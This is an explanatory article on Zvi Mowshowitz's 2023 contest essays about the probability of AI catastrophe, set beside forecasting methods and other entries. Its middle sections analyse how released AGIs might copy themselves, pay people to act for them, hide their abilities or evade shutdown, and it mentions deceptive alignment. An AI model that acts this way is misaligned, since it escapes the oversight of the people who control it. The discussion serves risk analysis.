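# Zvi Mowshowitz's "To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens"

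## What is the essay, and what was it written to answer?

"To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens" is an essay by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz about how to judge the odds that humanity loses control of advanced artificial intelligence and that this ends in catastrophe. Mowshowitz published it on 31 May 2023 on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, with a copy on the discussion forum LessWrong. The title states the essay's advice, which Mowshowitz also gives in *The Crux List*, a companion post published the same day. He observes there that people who argue about AI risk tend to ask how likely a particular outcome is under particular conditions. For anyone trying to figure things out, he writes, "a better question would be, in that scenario: What happens?"

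Mowshowitz is a former trader and former professional player of the card game Magic, according to *Zvi Mowshowitz* on Scene Wiki, an index of people who appear in the blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes long weekly round-ups of AI news on his own blog.

"To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens" is one of four posts on "the conditional probability of doom" that Mowshowitz entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He published them the day before his round-up of 1 June 2023, *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, where he called them "a four-part thing". He wrote there that he was happy with the posts but had learned not to put up four within ten minutes, because people dislike it. In the same round-up he welcomed a one-sentence statement, signed that week by the heads of the three leading AI laboratories, that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and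 nuclear war as a global priority. On LessWrong the essay received 81 points, the most of the four, and no comments.

Each of the other three posts covers a different related topic. *Stages of Survival* describes the stages through which very capable AI might arrive and who would be in control at each. *Types and Degrees of Alignment* distinguishes the many meanings of "alignment", the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct fit what humans want. *The Crux List* lists questions whose answers could change a person's estimate of the danger.

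### The contest and its two questions

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest opened on 10 March 2023 and closed on 31 May, the day Mowshowitz posted the essay. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that would influence the organisation's views on one of two questions. The first was "What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?" The second was how likely humanity would be, if AGI arrives by 2070, to "suffer an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system". Mowshowitz submitted his entries under the second question.

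AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Schukraft and Favaloro used it for AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". A firm could give such a system its bookkeeping in the morning, its contract negotiations in the afternoon and its product research the next day, and pay no more than the staff would have cost. A chess program falls far short of this, however well it plays. The organisers called the concept "notoriously thorny" and accepted essays built on neighbouring ideas, such as human-level AI, because they were mainly interested in the threat from AI.

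An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of the population and left the rest free to rebuild would be horrific, but not existential. People disagree about the second half of the definition, because it is unclear how much of its future humanity could lose before the term applies.

Loss of control means that AI systems decide what happens and humans no longer do. A family that hires someone to manage its money keeps control as long as it can read the accounts and dismiss the manager. If the manager makes every decision and the family can do neither, the family has lost control, even if the money is still there and the manager still pays the bills. Loss of control comes in degrees, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence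 (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). The contest's second question concerns the most severe and persistent cases, in which the harm reaches everyone and nobody can stop it.

The wording still leaves some cases ambiguous. If two AGIs, each obeying a different government, started a war that ended civilisation, it would be unclear whether anyone had lost control of either one. Mowshowitz reports in *The Crux List* that when people on Twitter classified 20 concrete scenarios as catastrophic or not, they disagreed strongly about most of them. Some of the spread in published estimates may therefore come from people who expect much the same future but classify it differently.

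The second question is also conditional, so any answer to it has to be read alongside the person's estimate of whether AGI will arrive. Someone who gives AGI by 2070 a 50% chance, and catastrophe given AGI a 10% chance, puts the overall chance of catastrophe by that route at 5%. Someone who is certain of AGI and puts the conditional risk at 5% reaches the same overall figure, but holds quite different views about how likely and how dangerous AGI is. By assuming that AGI arrives, the contest removed the argument about dates from the second question and left the argument about what such systems would do and what humans could do about them.

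### What the judges wanted

The contest offered $225,000 in prizes: two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. It succeeded a competition by the Future Fund, another philanthropic body, which had since closed. The organisers hoped, among other things, that people who had started writing for that competition would publish what they had, so they accepted anything first posted on or after 23 September 2022.

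Each essay had to clearly address one question. The rules, as summarised in EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, set no word limit but warned that essays over 5,000 words were harder to engage with. LessWrong lists Mowshowitz's main essay as a nine-minute read and *The Crux List* as a 33-minute read, which at an ordinary reading speed puts the first well under 5,000 words and the second well over. Entrants could submit as many pieces as they liked but could win only once, so the four posts could win at most one prize.

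Essays were judged by how much they influenced a small panel of Open Philanthropy employees. The fuller version of the announcement, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum and also called *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said the prizes would go to the essays that did most to "substantively inform" the panel's thinking, and that an essay could do this in several ways. The judges could hardly have tested the essays for accuracy, since the events in question might be decades away. An essay also didn't have to persuade them. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that the judges sometimes liked an entry for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, because a clear argument is easier for others to answer.

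The panelists' initial probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

Those figures help show whom the essay had to persuade as a contest entry. Even the least worried member of the panel gave the danger about one chance in twenty. A reader with that estimate accepted that AGI could end human control for good but thought it probably would not. There is little point in arguing to such a reader that the risk exists. The dispute is over how a person gets from "this could happen" to a number like 5%, and whether that reasoning is sound.

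### The forecaster's vocabulary

Forecasters have terms for such routes, and a kitchen renovation can explain most of them. Suppose a couple wants to know whether their new kitchen will be ready by the date the builder promised.

The couple might begin by asking about other kitchen renovations in the same town. These form a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. If 35 of 50 such jobs ran late, the base rate of lateness is 70%. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. The couple could use 70% as their prior, the probability they give to a late finish before considering any evidence about their own builder.

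The couple then learns that the materials are already in the garage and that the builder finished the last four jobs on time. If such facts are three times as common among punctual jobs as among late ones, the punctual side of the odds is multiplied by three. The odds of a late finish go from 7 to 3 down to 7 to 9, a probability of about 44%. The prior still matters, because the same facts would have left the couple at 75% if they had started from 90%.

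The same arithmetic shows how far apart the contest's judges were. The least worried panelist put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and the most worried put it at 50%, which is even odds. To move the first panelist to the second's position, an essay would have had to supply considerations nineteen times more likely to hold in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. A single essay seldom does that. If two careful people disagree that much, the cause is more likely to be where they started or how they think forecasting should work.

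To take the outside view is to forecast from similar past cases, as the couple does when it settles on 70% and declines to hear about the builder's plans. To take the inside view is to forecast from a model of how this case works. The couple would do this by reasoning that the electrician comes on Monday, the plaster needs a week to dry, and the worktop cannot go in before the cupboards. The outside view protects people from their own optimism, because the kitchens that ran late also had plans. However, it needs a suitable class of past cases, and the forecast can change greatly depending on which class is chosen. For example, the figure may be 70% for all kitchens in the town but 20% for all kitchens by this builder.

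The difficulty is tolerable with kitchens but severe with AGI, as those who use the method acknowledge. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, another entry to the contest, notes that on some accounts reference classes are the best starting point for a forecast even when they feel unintuitive, but grants that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Proposed reference classes include the effects of human intelligence, corporations, and today's most advanced AI systems. These differ so much that choosing among them already requires some opinion about what AGI would be like.

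Mowshowitz's title shows that he favors the inside view. He makes this explicit at the end of *Types and Degrees of Alignment*, where he urges readers to "think hard about the concrete details and logical arguments" rather than fall back on metaphors or "normality heuristics", which assume that things will go on roughly as they have.

The four posts also repeatedly use the word "crux", which means a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Suppose the couple disagree about whether the kitchen will be done by Christmas, and both would change their minds on learning whether the worktop is in stock. That question is their crux, and a phone call to check will help more than further argument. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, a request for contributions on LessWrong, uses the word for an uncertainty that, once resolved, might significantly shift someone's estimate of existential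 risk from AI. Finding cruxes works best when there are few of them. Mowshowitz doubts that this is true of AI risk, and takes the length of *The Crux List* as a sign that there is "no compact central disagreement", only many smaller ones that affect each other. If he is right, no single fact would bring the panelist at 5% and the panelist at 50% into agreement.

### The result

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions and announced the winners on 29 September 2023. Schukraft reported that the first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for *AGI and the EMH* and to Quintin Pope for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The second prizes went to David Wheaton for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and to Zach Freitas-Groff for the work on reference classes, titled *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen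 for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and to Alex Bates for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*.

None of Mowshowitz's four posts won, but this is weak evidence about their quality. Only six of the 135 submissions could win, and Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked a different set. He added that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that readers should not take the selection as Open Philanthropy's settled preferences in research.

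The list is more informative about what this panel found useful. Most of the titles suggest later AGI or lower risk. Some winners dispute a particular way AI might become dangerous, such as deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while holding other aims. Others work on numerical estimates, starting from reference classes or from uncertainty about a calculation's inputs.

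Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave a $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that ran from June to October 2022. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI, and disclosed that it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. The announcement did not give new probabilities for the panel, and readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how the winning essays had changed the judges' minds.

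## What does Mowshowitz ask the reader to work through?

In *Stages of Survival*, Mowshowitz says that "To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens" focuses on the questions most likely to change the minds of the people he hoped to persuade. The questions and arguments below come from its three companion posts, which cover a wider range of topics.

Very little of this material concerns how to choose a reference class. *The Crux List* never uses the terms "reference class" or "base rate", and questions about how to reason under uncertainty take up well under a tenth of it. Most of the rest concerns what people, companies, governments and AGIs would do, and how each would respond to the others. Mowshowitz uses history as evidence about one mechanism at a time. For example, he asks how well property rights have protected populations with little power, because some people expect property rights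 to protect humans from AGIs.

The list has hundreds of questions, and a commenter on *The Crux List* asked, "If everything is a crux, is anything a crux?" Mowshowitz answered that in general nothing is, and that this was one of his main points. Another commenter doubted that some of the questions were important. Someone, apparently Mowshowitz, agreed that many were unlikely to be crucial, but replied that each had come up in real arguments or could change his own view. That is a good defence of the list as a record of disagreement, but the list is less useful to someone who wants a probability, because Mowshowitz doesn't rank the questions or explain how to combine the answers.

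### Why "what happens?" differs from "how could this go well?"

Mowshowitz thinks that many of the questions people ask about AGI come from hopeful thinking, or from choosing a good outcome and working backward to what would produce it. Suppose a town wants to know whether its lake will still have fish in twenty years. If the council asks how the fish could survive, it might answer that anglers could agree on a quota, wardens could enforce it, and a hatchery could replace the catch. That shows only that a good outcome is possible. To predict what will happen, the council has to start with the lake's current situation, in which 300 people own boats, the price of fish is rising, and the only warden works weekdays. It then has to work out what the boat owners will do on Saturday, and what their neighbours will do once they see it.

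Working backward is still a good way to plan, since the council cannot introduce a quota nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz does it in *Stages of Survival*, where he looks for even an implausible way out of each scenario and urges readers to find a stable, non-catastrophic end state and a path to it. The mistake is to assume the world will take a path because someone has found it. Pessimists can make the same mistake by starting with extinction and working backward to a series of events that would cause it.

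*Success without dignity*, an essay about how humanity might avoid catastrophe, illustrates the difference between asking how things could go well and asking what happens. It divides the later part of the problem into stopping misaligned AI of roughly human level and keeping AI aligned beyond that level. It also warns that once people have aligned AI of roughly human level, the world will probably change so much that nearly any outcome is possible. Someone asking how things could go well may be tempted to stop at the first aligned system, but predicting what happens also requires asking who owns that system, what they use it for, and what their competitors do next.

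### How hard will people try to keep control?

Mowshowitz thinks it is highly uncertain whether humans who noticed an uncontrolled AGI on the internet would do whatever it took to shut it down, though many people assume they would. In *The Crux List* he breaks this assumption into smaller questions. Who would notice, and would they tell anyone? Would governments act against a system that had broken no laws and was making a lot of people money? How long would the public put up with having no internet? Anyone who expects that "we" would act has to explain which people that means.

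People might try harder after a warning shot, an AI failure serious enough to alarm them but not to destroy them. Mowshowitz asks whether the response would reduce the danger, or whether governments would make everyday AI products less useful while development of more capable systems continued. He also asks whether people would keep redefining "warning shot" so that they never had to respond to one.

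Humans might also lose control without any accident, because keeping it costs money. Suppose two freight companies use AGIs to set prices and plan routes, but only the first has a manager check every decision before the AGI acts. If the AGI is usually right, the second company will be faster and cheaper, and the first will lose customers until it stops checking too. AGIs would then run the freight industry, though neither company wanted that. Mowshowitz asks how much people would sacrifice to avoid this, and how often a human supervisor would actually pay attention. He also asks what happens to AGIs that must keep their actions understandable to humans if their competitors don't have to.

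Competition doesn't always remove safeguards. Airliners still carry two pilots because regulators make every airline pay for them. A similar rule could protect the freight manager, provided it also covered foreign competitors. Anyone relying on such a rule has to consider whether governments would pass it and could enforce it across borders.

### A worked example: many people have AGIs

Mowshowitz calls the stages in *Stages of Survival* a "fake framework", a simplification to use only where it helps.

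| Stage | Situation |
|---|---|
| a | No existing model could become an AGI without new training |
| b | Such a model exists and needs only extra software around it, but nobody knows how to do this |
| c | Such a model exists, and people know how to turn it into an AGI |
| d | AGIs exist, all under human control |
| e | Some AGIs are outside human control |
| f | Most AGIs are outside human control, but humans still control the future |
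| g | AGIs control the future |
| h | AGIs also expand into space |

In stages b to g, it also matters whether there is one such system or group, a few, or many. In May 2023 Mowshowitz thought the world was probably in stage a. He expects it to move down the table by default, and from few systems towards many. Moving back is possible but harder.

Take a version of stage d in which many people have AGIs and all the AGIs obey their owners. What happens?

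The answer depends partly on what these AGIs can do. A commenter on *The Crux List* complained that people use "AGI" both for a machine that can reason about a wide variety of problems and learn new things, which GPT-4 more or less was, and for a machine capable of wiping out humanity. Another commenter proposed keeping the term for a system that could go on improving to superintelligence without further human research. A reply pointed out that such a system would not be much of a threat if each improvement took five times as long as the one before. Releasing one GPT-4 might matter little, but Mowshowitz restricts the stages to AGIs that are "meaningfully capable" compared with the strongest one, so his argument concerns systems that could compete with any other.

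Some owners would want to release their AGIs. By 2023 people had tried to "free" Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Mowshowitz concludes that no ordinary deterrent would stop everyone. If a hundred million people had AGIs and a strict law deterred all but one in a million of them, a hundred people would still release theirs.

A technical safeguard might work better than a law if developers could build AGIs that their owners were unable to free. Mowshowitz thinks this would be extremely difficult. He also points out in *The Crux List* that even if developers managed it, an owner could simply do whatever the AGI asked. The AGI would then be in charge even though the safeguard still worked. Preventing this would require someone to monitor the owners as well as the AGIs.

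If prevention fails, the world enters stage e, and the authorities have to hunt down the released systems. A released AGI might have copied itself or paid people to act for it, and Mowshowitz observes that it could be hard to prove whether a person controls an AGI or the AGI controls the person. Hunting these systems down would be easier if they could run only on a few large cloud services, whose operators could switch them off, but shutting them down this way would require cooperation from every country that hosts such a service.

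People whose AGIs still obeyed them could help counter the released ones. Mowshowitz refers to the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that whatever an uncontrolled AI could do to gain influence, people with similarly capable AIs could do too. But the obedient AGIs might have to follow the law and wait for human approval, while the released ones did neither. Governments could make up for this by taxing the released systems or shutting them out of markets. Mowshowitz warns that the obedient AGIs might need very large advantages, and that a country that imposed such rules could fall behind one that didn't. The plan therefore needs strong international coordination and intrusive enforcement. He notes that similar efforts against ordinary software have had limited success.

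The authorities could keep the world in stage e without catching every released AGI, as long as they stopped the released share of AGI capability from growing. Suppose released AGIs start with 1% of all AGI capability, and the ratio of released to obedient capability rises by 20% a year. They would have half of the total after about 25 years. If the authorities shut down a sixth of them every year, the share would stay at 1%. Societies contain crime and computer viruses in roughly this way without eliminating them, which is a good reason to doubt that any leak must end in disaster. Several partial measures might also work together, such as locks that stop most owners from releasing their AGIs and taxes that slow down those that get loose. Mowshowitz accepts that a combination would be necessary but doesn't estimate how likely it is to work. It would have to keep working every year against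 systems that were becoming more capable and had reason to hide.

If the released share did grow, humans might still control the future in stage f. Competition among AGIs could push the price of their work down to its cost, so they never accumulated wealth, while humans kept the power to tax. But humans would have to collect taxes from systems with most of the world's AGI capability. Mowshowitz finds this stage "implausible if not contradictory" and includes it for completeness.

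The outlook is better if only one or a few groups have AGIs, because a few owners can more easily agree to keep them under control. The number might stay small if building an AGI remains too expensive for most groups. Otherwise, one group might have to perform a "pivotal act", a decisive step that prevents others from building their own. Mowshowitz adds that many such plans work much better, or only work, if the public never gets access to a model that people know how to turn into an AGI.

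### What would human-level alignment secure?

The example assumes that developers can make an AGI obey its owner. In *Types and Degrees of Alignment*, Mowshowitz writes that nobody knows how to do this reliably for systems more intelligent than humans. He also lists ten possible targets for alignment. Suppose a man who cannot sleep tells his AGI to get him the strongest pills it can find. An AGI that did what he said would buy them. One that did what he meant would look for something to help him sleep. One that did what was best for him might book a doctor's appointment, and one that served society might refuse to buy the pills without a prescription.

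Mowshowitz argues that developers have to choose one main target, because a machine cannot serve two masters any more than a person can. A commenter objected that people serve several masters all the time, including their families, their countries and themselves. People can do this in everyday conflicts, which they usually settle by compromise, but some conflicts allow no compromise, and users could deliberately put an AGI into one.

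Mowshowitz also grades alignment by strength. He calls the alignment of existing chatbots "fragile" because it usually holds in familiar situations but often breaks in unfamiliar ones, or when users look for ways around it. An AGI with "human-level" alignment would care about at least some people and human values roughly as much as a typical person does, and would be about as hard to push into bizarre behaviour. "Robust" alignment would reliably lead to outcomes that humans value, even in situations far from anything in the system's training.

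Human-level alignment would be a great achievement, since an AGI that had it would be no more likely than an ordinary factory manager to poison a town to raise output. But ordinary people care much more about some people than others, and some who gained great power over strangers have used it terribly. People also treat each other decently partly because they need each other. A manager who cheats the staff may lose them, but an AGI that could do all the work itself would not have that reason for restraint. Mowshowitz doubts that human-level alignment would protect humans for long, given human history, competition between AGIs, and the likelihood that AGIs would change. An AGI that spent resources on human welfare would have less left for its own growth than a rival that spent nothing on it.

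According to *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance", not about loving humanity. Developers with that aim would not have to rely on an AGI's affection for people. But more would depend on the people who give the instructions, so it would be more important to know what those people would choose.

The commenter on *Types and Degrees of Alignment* also argued that several fragile methods might be robust when combined. A filter that blocks any reply containing the word "bomb" is easy to get around, but it may be useful as one layer among several. Layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. If a capable AGI could recognise and avoid all of them in the same way, adding more would do little good.

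Even with robust alignment, Mowshowitz writes, humans would have to keep choosing to stay in control, or "somehow be unable to choose differently". The commenter called the second option self-contradictory, because people who cannot choose differently are not in control. Constitutions create a milder form of this tension when they prevent an ordinary majority from changing some rules. The objection is strong against permanently locking in human control, but if people remain free to hand over control, a forecaster still has to explain why they wouldn't.

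### Would a misaligned AGI spare humans?

Even if alignment fails and AGIs control the future, humans might survive because they are useful, because the AGIs respect their property, or because, as Elon Musk has suggested, the AGIs find them interesting. In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz asks what would keep any of these reasons true over time.

The argument that humans would remain useful to AGIs rests on comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from operating. Similarly, AGIs that were better than humans at everything might still leave some work to humans. But that work might not pay enough to live on. If AGIs could use the resources that keep a person alive to run a more productive machine, they would have no economic reason to keep the person alive.

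Even if AGIs needed property rights among themselves, those rights might not protect humans, because AGIs could respect one another's property and still take what belonged to humans. They might make agreements that humans could not join, for example by reading each other's source code to check that a promise was genuine.

More hopefully, keeping humans alive might take only a tiny share of the resources the AGIs controlled. A single AGI ruling the world could spare that share even if it cared about humans only slightly. If many AGIs were competing, each would have a reason to withhold those resources, and any concern for humans would have to last through a long period of rivalry and change. Mowshowitz acknowledges that competition might restrain individual AGIs when he asks whether humans could play them off against each other, but it could also make human survival harder to secure.

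*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* claims, deliberately without caveats, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. This is easier to believe if there is one such system and people control many others of similar strength, as in stage e, than if AGIs already run the world.

### Surprises and rules of thumb

Any detailed forecast will leave things out, so it matters whether surprises tend to help or hurt. In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz describes two opposite reactions to a highly uncertain future. One is to assume things will work out, since humanity is still here and nobody has established a particular route to disaster. The other is to assume things will probably go badly, since most possible arrangements of atoms don't include humans and most random changes are for the worse.

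The argument about atoms is weak as it stands. Most possible arrangements of atoms excluded humans in every past century too, yet many people's lives improved. That happened because people choose changes rather than making them at random, and they undo many that go wrong. The argument is stronger if humans no longer choose the changes.

A surprise is also more likely to hurt whichever side needs more things to go right. If safety requires a lock, a treaty and a monitoring system all to work, a surprise is more likely to break one of them than to make them unnecessary. But a surprise is more likely to stop an AGI that needs a long run of successes to escape.

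Rules of thumb can fail in a similar way, because people learned them under conditions that AGI may change. One example is the disputed claim that, above some modest level, more intelligent people do not earn more or have better lives. This might suggest that superhuman intelligence would bring little extra power. Mowshowitz asks whether the pattern, if real, would hold for a much larger gap in intelligence, for large numbers of such minds, or for minds without human physical limits. The answer depends on what causes the pattern. If very clever people do no better because others resent them, an AGI might avoid that resentment by hiding its abilities. If extra intelligence stops being useful beyond a certain point, the pattern might apply to AGIs as well. We cannot tell which explanation is right from data on human incomes alone.

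## Can base rates and multiplied probabilities forecast the outcome of AGI?

In the spring of 2023, shortly before posting the essay, Mowshowitz argued about AI risk with the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) pointed out that nobody in Gutenberg's day really knew what the printing press would bring. It enabled the scientific revolution and perhaps also the Wars of Religion, and Cowen would still accept it "in a heartbeat". He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including those that end in extinction. He also distrusted how people become alarmed about AI, arguing that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future, so people grow more pessimistic the longer they reason from a blank slate.

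Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some. Part of his case for going ahead with AI doesn't depend on the odds. He thinks the calm of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so holding AI back would not preserve it.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had moved from total uncertainty to reassurance without an argument. He argued that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what would happen, and that would be a reason to worry. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want doesn't reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, because the items need not be equally likely. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%.

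He also suggested a probability of 50% for any statement one knows nothing about. This has a similar weakness to the list of alien motives, because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who sorts AI futures into extinction and survival would start with a 50% chance of extinction, while someone who sorts them into extinction, stagnation and prosperity would start with a third.

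In a passage-by-passage reply to Cowen's post, Mowshowitz accepted agnosticism for almost all past and present technology but rejected it for AI above some level of capability. He thinks that once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible by his values, and that this holds even if a reader rejects many of the detailed assumptions. If he is right, a terrible outcome can still be likely even though each scenario leading to one is unlikely. But neither agnosticism nor this reasoning about unlikely scenarios can establish whether he is right about most outcomes.

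### What do reference classes give?

Alexander also showed how easily people can produce opposite base rates. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a base rate of about 0% for inventions that kill everyone. But more intelligent human species have followed less intelligent ones about a dozen times, and by Alexander's count the older species died out every time, which suggests a base rate of about 100% for extinction. Writers on LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

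In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to calculate base rates properly. The main argument for the method is its record elsewhere. Freitas-Groff cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who think the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who observe that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. Base rates can also test theories. For example, if intelligence leads any being to seek resources and protect itself, as it does according to some arguments about AGI, then intelligent animals should do so too.

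These are Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures for the classes that bear on extinction:

| Reference class | What the rate measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
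| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

The average for new species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats. However, the two classes that Alexander contrasted give about 4% and 7%, which are much closer together than 0% and 100%, and this is some support for counting.

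No invention has caused human extinction, and nobody would be here to record it if one had. The estimated extinction rate for inventions therefore comes from a statistical assumption, which amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. With that assumption, counting eighty individual inventions gives a rate of about 0.6%, while counting seven broad categories gives about 6%.

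A different problem with the species class is deciding which species to include. Alexander counted only our closest relatives, while Freitas-Groff also included island birds and other mammals. To choose between them, a forecaster has to decide whether AGIs would relate to humans as we did to earlier human species or as we do to sparrows. That depends partly on whether AGIs would want the same land, energy and materials that humans need, so the forecaster has to reason about AGIs themselves.

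Freitas-Groff accepts that every stage involves judgement and offers the reference classes as a starting point. Some are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. The more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

The reference classes give a prior of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, depending on how Freitas-Groff combines them, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He also estimated that AGI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's current resources, with averages from about 16% to 26%. Existential risk should fall somewhere between the two sets of figures, because it includes permanent loss of power as well as extinction. On this evidence, the danger is too large to dismiss as speculation, but most of the classes don't support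 a probability of doom above 50%.

### What happens when forecasters multiply?

Forecasters can also split the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. In a review of AI risk forecasts, Hadshar quotes the first four steps of a well-known estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that advanced AI that can plan and act becomes feasible, and an 80% chance that people have strong incentives to deploy it. He gives a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems then seek power and cause enormous damage. The product is about 14%, and two further steps lower the chance of catastrophe by 2070 to about 5%.

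The result depends heavily on whether the conditions are listed for catastrophe or for survival. Suppose catastrophe requires six things to happen, each with a 60% chance. The chance of all six is 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 4.7%, so a person who finds every step more likely than not ends up almost sure that humanity is safe. Now suppose instead that survival requires six things, such as developers solving alignment and governments cooperating, and each again has a 60% chance. The chance of survival is then also about 4.7%. These results can't both be right, because the chances of catastrophe and survival should add up to 100%, and these add up to less than 10%. At least one list must contain a condition that isn't necessary, or probabilities that are too low when taken together.

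Simple multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Every step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all six is now about 27%, because they tend to happen together in the hard case. Once the first three steps have happened, the fourth has about an 88% chance.

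Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a misleadingly low result when forecasters set the steps' odds too low or wrongly treat the steps as independent. Critics call this the "multiple-stage fallacy." Forecasters can avoid it by estimating each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and by including other routes to the same outcome.

But people who distrust long arguments can reasonably reply that detail makes a story more convincing and less probable. "The bakery will close" must be at least as likely as "the bakery will close because the landlord doubles the rent and the baker moves to Lisbon". Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the second more likely because it is easier to picture. Anyone who works through Mowshowitz's questions, picks the most likely answer to each, and treats the resulting history as a forecast risks making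 this mistake. Multiplying probabilities at least makes that person estimate how likely each step is.

### Which average?

Alex Bates, one of the contest's third-prize winners, kept Carlsmith's steps but used a spread of probabilities for each one. Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and fed the variation in their answers into a model. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. The respondents' own estimates were generally much higher. The model's results are lower because one very low probability makes the whole product low, and when opinions about every step vary widely, many combinations include at least one very low probability.

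The kind of average used affects how reassuring this is. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1% risk or one with a 50% risk. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 7%.

The arithmetic mean is the correct way to find the chance of catastrophe here. Among 100 worlds of each kind, catastrophe would strike one of the safer worlds and 50 of the more dangerous ones, or 51 out of 200. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are two people's opinions about the same world, since neither opinion need be exactly right. Even then, many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds rather than the probabilities, which gives about 9%. Using a geometric mean also changes estimates based on reference classes, lowering Freitas-Groff's figure for new species from 6.7% to 0.5%.

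A person can therefore agree with Bates that the risk is probably low and still put the overall chance of catastrophe quite high. Bates also acknowledged that the result holds only if catastrophe requires a series of steps, so the earlier objections to lists of required steps also apply here.

After this statistical exercise, Bates wanted people to spend less effort on the overall number and more on finding out which kind of world we live in. The most useful question for this was whether humanity could stop an AI with substantial resources from taking over, which is the kind of question that fills *The Crux List*. Non-experts in the survey gave humanity roughly even odds, while experts gave it about one chance in four, and this step explained almost all of the difference between the groups' results.

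### The Persuasion Tournament

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also collected forecasts for nearer dates from people who disagreed about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, roughly half of them experts and half superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. It also gave prizes for good explanations.

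Hadshar reports these median forecasts:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humans within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The last two rows come from a post-tournament survey that only some participants answered. They are the closest to the contest's second question, though they cover only extinction.

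The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid them to persuade one another. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed slow written exchanges and large teams of mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter cited a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among practised forecasters, but even a much smaller one would matter for estimates like 0.38%.

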